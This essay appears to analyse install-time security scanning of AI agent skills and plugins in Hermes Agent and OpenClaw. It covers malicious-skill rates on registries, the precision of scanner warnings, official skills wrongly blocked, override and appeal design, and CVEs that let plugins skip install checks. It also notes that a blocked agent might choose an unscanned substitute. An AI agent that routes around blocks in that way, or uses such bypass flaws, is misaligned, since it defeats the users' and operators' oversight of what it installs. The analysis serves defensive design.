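Timing also affects the results. Koi audited ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign, before the registry scanned uploads. By the end of May, ClawHub had been scanning for almost four months and had grown to many times its earlier size. The share of checked ClawHub skills that VirusTotal had flagged also fell, from 36.2% in the data for *Context Matters*, from around March, to 8.0% in the data from 31 May. Neither study explains the drop, which could reflect changes in the skills, in VirusTotal, or in what the researchers counted as a flag.

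The unit of counting can also change the result. On skills.sh, scanners flagged 19.3% of skills, but 45.9% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill. A single publisher, who impersonated well-known brands, made 85 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Without that publisher, the rate would be 0.07%.

The 0.16% is also a minimum, and the true figure may be much higher. The researchers sampled 413 of the suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed. They judged that 1.9% were attacks the sandbox had missed, and that 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't gone off during the 60-second test. They call these potential threats and don't include them in the total. If all of them were attacks, the total would be about 4,100 skills, or 4%.

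None of this gives a rate for official skills. Liu and colleagues, for instance, left out the collections that agent vendors curate themselves.

### What a warning means when malicious skills are rare

The rate largely determines how likely a warning is to be correct. Suppose a scanner detects 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. In the set of 98,380 skills, it would flag 141 of the 157 malicious skills and 9,822 of the 98,223 harmless ones. About 1.4% of the 9,963 flagged skills, or one in 70, would be malicious.

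Before the scan, a skill had a one in 627 chance of being malicious. A warning raises that chance about ninefold, but malicious skills are so rare that 69 of every 70 warnings are still about harmless ones.

The figure drops almost in proportion when the source is cleaner. The next table keeps the detection rate at 90% and shows what share of warnings would be right for different sources and scanners. The last two rows use made-up rates for cleaner sources.

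| Malicious skills at the source | 10% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 in 2,857 (ClawHub in early February) | 55% | 92% | 99% |
| 157 in 98,380 | 1.4% | 13% | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Most of the scanner's warnings on ClawHub in early February were correct. At a source with one malicious skill in 10,000, the same scanner would give about 1,100 false warnings for every correct one. If the agent blocks skills on the scanner's verdict alone, each false warning could stop someone from using a working skill. The figures in the table hold only if the scanner makes the same share of mistakes at every source. That share might be lower for official skills if they are better documented than others, or higher if they do more powerful things.

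If the true rate on the two registries were nearer 4%, the first scanner's warnings would be right about 28% of the time instead of 1.4%. The uncertainty about Liu and colleagues' unconfirmed skills therefore greatly affects estimates of how often warnings on open registries are right.

Requiring two scanners to agree ought to help, but probably less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated, because both may flag a harmless skill that needs a password and a network connection. If their mistakes were unrelated, two scanners like the first one would both flag only 1% of harmless skills. With 157 harmful skills in every 98,380, about 11% of their joint warnings would then be right. *Context Matters* rechecked skills that had all received serious warnings from two scanners, and almost none still looked suspicious.

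Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than raising the detection rate. Perfect detection would raise the share of warnings that are correct only from 1.4% to 1.6%, while cutting false alarms to 1% would raise it to 13%. Some evidence suggests that very low false-alarm rates are possible. Wang and colleagues scanned 150,000 skills and didn't confirm 220 of the warnings, which is about 0.15% of the skills scanned. Nearly two-thirds of their system's warnings were right. The system's false-alarm rate was 5% on its own test set, so test sets may contain harder cases than an ordinary registry does. Nobody has counted the malicious skills it missed among the 150,000, so it is unclear how much detection it gave up for this precision.

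By the same calculation, at 157 malicious skills in 98,380, the benchmark results imply that about 26% of VirusTotal's warnings would be correct, compared with 0.7% for Sentry's scanner, even though Sentry's detects far more malicious skills. A skill that passed VirusTotal would still have about a one in 800 chance of being malicious, hardly better than the one in 627 chance before scanning. For a skill that passed Sentry's scanner, the chance would be about one in 30,000. VirusTotal's false-alarm rate is probably higher in practice than in the benchmark, which would put the share of correct warnings below 26%. A registry that ran both scanners could still reasonably treat a VirusTotal warning as grounds for holding a skill back, and a pass from Sentry's scanner as a reason to release one without further review.

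## What happened when agents blocked skills from trusted sources

A false warning does more harm when the agent refuses to install the skill than when it only displays the warning. In early 2026, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw both began blocking the installation of skills when a scan reported serious problems. Nous Research exempted its own skills within days of Hermes Agent's first tagged release, and OpenClaw removed its built-in block after about two months.

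### Hermes Agent's blocked email skill

Hermes's official catalogue includes AgentMail, a skill that gives the agent its own email inbox. The project lead at Nous Research reported in GitHub issue 1006 that Hermes refused to install it.

The scanner rated the AgentMail skill "dangerous" because it mentioned both Hermes's configuration file and the command `pip install mcp`. Mentioning the configuration file can be a sign that a package is meant to make changes that outlast the session. The command downloads a Python package, which can contain anything. Both mentions are normal in setup instructions.

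Hermes's policy table should have let the skill through anyway, because it accepts official skills whatever the verdict. But the function that decided on installations worked in this order:

1. If the verdict was "dangerous", it refused the skill.
2. Otherwise, it looked up the source and the verdict in the policy table.
3. If the table called for a block and the user had added `--force`, it installed the skill anyway.

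The function never reached the second step when the verdict was dangerous, so the exemption for official skills had no effect. `--force` didn't help either, because it applied only at the third step. The project lead rated the bug high severity because it affected official skills that mention configuration files or pip installs, "which is most of them".

The version 0.2.0 notes from Hermes Agent (2026), dated 12 March, list a security fix that stopped `--force` from overriding "dangerous" verdicts. That fix probably introduced the early refusal. The same release added AgentMail, so trying to install each official skill before the release would have revealed the problem.

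### How Nous Research changed the rules

The issue proposed that Hermes check the policy table first, so that official skills would always install, and that `--force` override any block, even one caused by a dangerous verdict on a community skill.

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent v0.3.0 (v2026.3.17)* (2026), released five days after version 0.2.0, lists the bug as fixed. The fix made Hermes follow the policy table for dangerous verdicts. Nous Research may have adopted the proposal about `--force` for a time, but in the July code, `--force` can't override a dangerous verdict on a trusted or community skill.

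This solved the problem for official skills only. In the July code, any mention of Hermes's configuration file is still a critical finding, and one critical finding makes the verdict "dangerous". (The pip command is now a medium finding, which doesn't affect the verdict.) If AgentMail still mentions the file, Hermes installs it only because of where it comes from. Hermes would refuse an identical skill from Anthropic's repository, and the user couldn't override the refusal.

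Nous Research has also narrowed some of the scanner's patterns, which helps every publisher. According to comments in its code, a script can now read a setting from the computer's environment without triggering a finding, as long as the setting's name doesn't suggest a secret. The introduction to the file still says that any finding blocks a community skill, but the code rates a skill with only medium and low findings as safe. The introduction probably dates from a stricter version.

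Narrowing a pattern is usually a better fix than exempting a publisher. A community author who wrote the same setup instructions as AgentMail would have triggered the same false alarm, and the exemption would not have helped them.

### OpenClaw's built-in block

Starting with release 2026.3.31, OpenClaw (2026) blocked plugin installation if the built-in scanner produced critical findings or failed to finish. The developers listed this as a breaking change and warned that some plugins that used to install might now need the `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install` override.

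In *Security Gates With No Keys*, Wu Long describes trying to install a community plugin that runs coding agents such as Codex from within OpenClaw. The plugin has to start another program to run these agents. The scanner found the line that does this, and OpenClaw blocked the installation. Wu Long reports that the override also failed and that a `--trust` option mentioned in community documentation didn't exist.

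Wu Long thought the block was fair in principle, given the earlier malicious skills, but wanted every refusal to come with a documented override that works and leaves a record. This is one user's account, and it doesn't explain why the override failed. But the block looks like a false alarm, because OpenClaw's current installation guide uses the same plugin as an example.

In June OpenClaw replaced the block with the operator install policy, under which operators supply a program that controls what may be installed. The release notes, *2026.6.2* (2026), mention clearer diagnostics and troubleshooting as a benefit but don't mention false alarms or complaints, so it is unclear whether experiences like Wu Long's influenced the decision. OpenClaw still accepts the old override option, presumably so that old installation scripts don't fail, but the option no longer does anything.

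The change suits operators who write a policy, because they can decide which findings matter on their own machines. But operators who don't write one have lost the protection that the March release added. ClawHub's checks still cover community plugins installed from it. For a plugin from npm or a Git repository, OpenClaw asks the user to confirm the source and accept the plugin's capabilities, but neither step includes a check for dangerous code.

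### Flaws in the gates themselves

Issue 1006 made Hermes block skills it should have installed. OpenClaw, by contrast, had two flaws that could let plugins past its checks.

The first is CVE-2026-41377, a publicly recorded security flaw. In versions before 2026.3.31, a failed security scan triggered a warning but didn't stop users from installing a plugin, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-41377 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. OSV's *CVE-2026-41377* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.1 out of 10. GCVE (2026) includes an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which recorded no known exploitation.

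When a scan fails, it is safer to scan again, and to refuse the package if the scanner keeps failing. The old behaviour could be defended as a choice to warn users instead of blocking them, but a failed scan gives users no basis for a decision, and an attacker may be able to cause the failure. However, refusing packages means that a broken scanner can hold up security fixes.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-62193, affected the install policy soon after OpenClaw introduced it. OSV's *CVE-2026-62193* (2026) explains that some of the code for installing plugins could skip the policy in versions from 2026.6.5 until the fix in 2026.6.9. The flaw mattered most to operators who had written a policy, since the others had none to skip. OSV scores it 6.9, also medium. MITRE's *CVE-2026-62193* credits Rex Liu with reporting it and, like the record of the earlier flaw, shows no known exploitation.

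Version 2026.6.9 also fixed a more serious flaw in the plugin installation commands. The flaw could let less trusted callers exceed their authority, and OSV's *CVE-2026-62194* (2026) scores it 8.7 for severity.

Developers can look for such mistakes by running a few test packages through every installation route, including the command line, the web interface, automatic setup and updates. The tests should include an official skill that should install, a package that should fail, and a scan that crashes halfway. The first would have exposed Hermes's bug, and the other two cover the kinds of failure in OpenClaw's medium-severity flaws.

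### Comparing the expected loss with the cost of blocking

Whether to block a package depends on three quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the package is harmful, given its source and the scanner's verdict
- *L*, the loss if the user installs it and it is harmful
- *C*, the cost of blocking it if it is harmless

Blocking is better when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. The chance of harm, *p*, is usually small, so comparing *p* × *L* with *C* is enough.

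As a hypothetical example, if credential theft would cost a user $20,000 and going without a useful skill would cost $20, blocking the skill is worthwhile when the chance of theft is more than about one in 1,000.

This example compares an unknown skill with an official one. The unknown skill comes from the registries where Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. For the official skill, we guess that one release in 100,000 is harmful. The ordinary scanner in the table detects 90% of harmful skills and flags 10% of harmless ones. The precise scanner also detects 90% of harmful skills but flags only 0.1% of harmless ones.

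| Skill and evidence | Chance of harm | Expected loss from installing | Better choice at a blocking cost of $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, flagged by the ordinary scanner | 0.009% | $1.80 | Install |
| Official, flagged by the precise scanner | 0.9% | $180 | Block |
| Unknown, passed by the ordinary scanner | 0.018% | $4 | Install |
| Unknown, not scanned | 0.16% | $32 | Block until scanned |
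| Unknown, flagged by the ordinary scanner | 1.4% | $280 | Block |

A warning from the ordinary scanner should block the unknown skill but not the official one. A warning from the precise scanner, which rarely raises false alarms, should block either. Exempting official skills from every verdict, as Hermes does, therefore goes too far if the vendor has a precise scanner.

The ordinary scanner's warning would justify blocking an official skill if more than about one official release in 9,000 were harmful. Nobody has published enough data to show whether the true rate is above or below that, so the rate used here is a guess.

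The decision also depends on how much the user could lose. If a company would lose $1 million in a theft, the expected loss from the first skill in the table rises to $90, so the company should block it. If a sandbox limits the loss to $200, the expected loss from the flagged unknown skill falls to $2.80, and a hobbyist could reasonably install it. This is one reason vendors shouldn't set the same rule for everyone.

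The calculation also omits two reasons to block at a lower chance of harm than the rule suggests. A small company might pay extra to avoid a loss that could ruin it, and a theft can harm customers who had no say in the installation.

### Block, warn or hold for review

Warning users limits the harm from a false alarm, but it only helps if people act on the warning. In Anthropic's experiment, 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. If users refused the flagged unknown skill at the same rate, the expected loss would fall only from $280 to about $240. People may be more careful when they install a package, especially if they have to type its name, as in OpenClaw, but nobody seems to have measured this.

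Warnings work best for weak evidence, where a block would do more harm than good. Nous Research uses them this way for an optional second scan with NVIDIA's SkillEvaluator. Hermes shows the user each finding with its file and line before asking for confirmation. The findings never block the installation because, according to Nous Research, the tool can make mistakes, for instance by flagging a Git repository's address as an email address. A vendor could also test any new scanner this way and count its false alarms before letting it block anything.

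ClawHub also offers some skills that carry a warning. Its page for the security skill hermes-attestation-guardian shows a benign result from VirusTotal and a "suspicious" result, with medium confidence, from OpenClaw's own review. The page still gives the installation commands. It separately lists what the skill needs, including sensitive credentials, and explains that these labels are not part of the verdict. This separation is helpful because users can often tell whether a skill should need their credentials, but may not know what to do with a "suspicious" result.

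Holding a release for review makes most sense for official skills, because one review serves everyone who wants to install them. Suppose 10,000 people are waiting for the official skill that the ordinary scanner flagged. The expected loss from letting it through is $18,000, or $1.80 each. If a day's delay costs each person $1, holding it costs $10,000 plus the reviewer's time. Holding it is therefore better than installing it at once, provided the reviewer would recognise a harmful release. It is also far better than blocking the skill permanently, which would cost those people about $200,000.

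The result changes if the release fixes a security flaw that attackers are already using. Every day of delay then adds to the expected loss, so the registry should review such releases first.

### Who may override a block

An override helps when the user knows something that the scanner doesn't. The user may have read the code, or may have written it.

Hermes doesn't let anyone override a "dangerous" verdict, but a scanner that relies on text patterns isn't accurate enough for its verdicts to be final. Blocking overrides would be sensible for known malware, which hardly anyone needs to install.

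The rules are also hard to understand. Nous Research's documentation illustrates `--force` with Anthropic's PDF skill, but under the July code the option doesn't affect whether Hermes accepts that skill. Hermes treats Anthropic's repository as trusted, so it accepts skills with a "caution" verdict even without `--force`, and `--force` can't override a "dangerous" verdict.

In OpenClaw, users can accept the install policy's warnings but can't lift its blocks. The web interface shows the warning and offers an "Install anyway" button. On the command line, a user who has already reviewed the package can add an option that accepts every warning raised by that one command. The acceptance doesn't carry over to later installations, which is better than a permanent setting that people switch on once and forget.

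A record of overrides lets an organisation find the affected machines if a package later proves harmful. MolTrust found in the source code that when Hermes blocks a skill, it deletes the downloaded copy and writes the event to an audit log. For skills it installs from GitHub or a web address, Hermes records the source, the fingerprint of the contents, the scanner's version and the findings. An organisation would also want to know who approved each override and why, as JFrog's waivers record for ordinary software.

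Vendors could also use overrides to find scanner rules that need repair. If users keep overriding one pattern and the packages turn out to be harmless, the pattern is probably too broad. Nous Research describes a similar feature in Hermes, which reviews the user's past approvals of terminal commands and suggests permanent rules for those they approve most often. It adds a rule only if the user picks it, and it never suggests one for recursive deletion or other destructive actions, however often the user has approved them.

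### Appeals for publishers

A user's override only allows the package on one computer, so the publisher also needs a way to have a mistaken block removed for everyone. Using the figures above, a false alarm that stops 10,000 people from installing a skill costs them $200,000 in total, so it is worth paying someone to spend a few hours checking the block.

OpenClaw separates user overrides from publisher appeals. When a user accepts a warning, ClawHub doesn't rescan the plugin or release a blocked version to other people. If ClawHub hides or blocks a plugin, the documentation directs its publisher to steps in the publishing guide. This separation is right because a user who accepts a risk on their own computer shouldn't be accepting it for anyone else.

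Hermes doesn't seem to have a comparable process for skills. An author whose skill gets a dangerous verdict by mistake can rewrite the flagged line or ask the maintainers to change the pattern. When Hermes blocked AgentMail, the project lead could propose a change to the program and have it in a release within days, but an outside author has to persuade the maintainers. MolTrust has opened a discussion with them about letting publishers verify their identity, but under its proposal a dangerous verdict would still block a verified publisher's skill.

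A publisher needs to know which rule matched, and on which line, to make a useful appeal. A person should then review the exact version that the scanner flagged, within a stated time. If the rule was wrong, the registry should correct it so that other authors don't have the same problem. Sometimes the publisher will need to change the skill instead. For example, a fuller description might be enough to clear the OpenClaw maintainer's Roku skill.

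### Whether a vendor may exempt its own skills

The best argument for exempting Hermes's official skills is that they share a repository with the agent, but they can also rely on code from outside it. AgentMail's instructions, for example, mention downloading an outside package called `mcp`, and the command doesn't specify a version. A user who trusts everything Nous Research wrote could therefore still receive a harmful version of `mcp`.

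An exemption also gives the vendor less reason to fix its scanner. While Hermes was blocking official skills, the maintainers had the same problem as community authors and treated it as a high-severity bug. Once the exemption worked, they could ignore false alarms on their own skills. They have still narrowed several patterns since then, but a mention of the configuration file remains a critical finding for everyone else.

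The vendor also has to identify its own skills reliably. At the time of issue 1006, Hermes gave the highest trust level to sources whose names began with "official/". According to a comment in the July code, people can choose such names on GitHub, so Hermes now bases trust on where the skill actually came from. Mistaking someone else's skill for an official one would be serious, because no verdict can block a skill at the highest trust level.

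OpenClaw's exemption for official plugins is narrower than Hermes's. Official plugins skip some of OpenClaw's own checks, but the operator's install policy can still block them, so a hospital that wants to review every plugin can include official ones. Hermes's policy table is part of the program, and the July code has no setting for blocking an official skill that gets a dangerous verdict.

A vendor could avoid most false alarms without ignoring the scanner. It could scan each official skill before release and list the serious findings it accepts, with a reason for each, as NVIDIA does. The agent would ignore the listed findings and hold the skill if the scanner reported a new one. For AgentMail, Nous Research could accept the mention of the configuration file as part of the setup. If an attacker later added a line that read the user's saved passwords, the scanner would report a new finding,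 and the update would wait for a reviewer. Anyone able to change the skill would have to be prevented from editing the list, or the attacker could add the new finding to it.

### What an unattended agent should do

If something goes wrong while an agent is running unattended, nobody may notice for hours. Waiting until morning for approval often does little harm by comparison, so the agent should install only what a person or a policy has already approved.

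Hermes and OpenClaw mostly work this way already. For example, scheduled jobs in Hermes load the skills in a project folder only if the user has marked the project as trusted. When another online service starts a Hermes session and no one can answer an approval request, Hermes refuses dangerous commands instead of waiting for a reply.

The agent's next step after a refusal also matters. When Hermes refuses a dangerous command in an unattended session, the agent is meant to find another way to do the task. But when a command matches one of the user's own "deny" rules, Hermes tells the agent not to retry or rephrase it. The stricter response is better for a blocked package, because an agent that can't install an official calendar skill might otherwise pick an unscanned one from an unknown author. In the example above, that would raise the expected loss from $1.80 to $32.

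The agent should instead continue any work that doesn't need the package, and leave the user a note with the package's name, its source and the scanner's findings. Hermes's approval prompts for commands are a good model for handling the user's reply. If a prompt expires before the user answers, a late reply has no effect. The user has to ask for the action again, which brings up a new prompt, and approving it once covers only that attempt.
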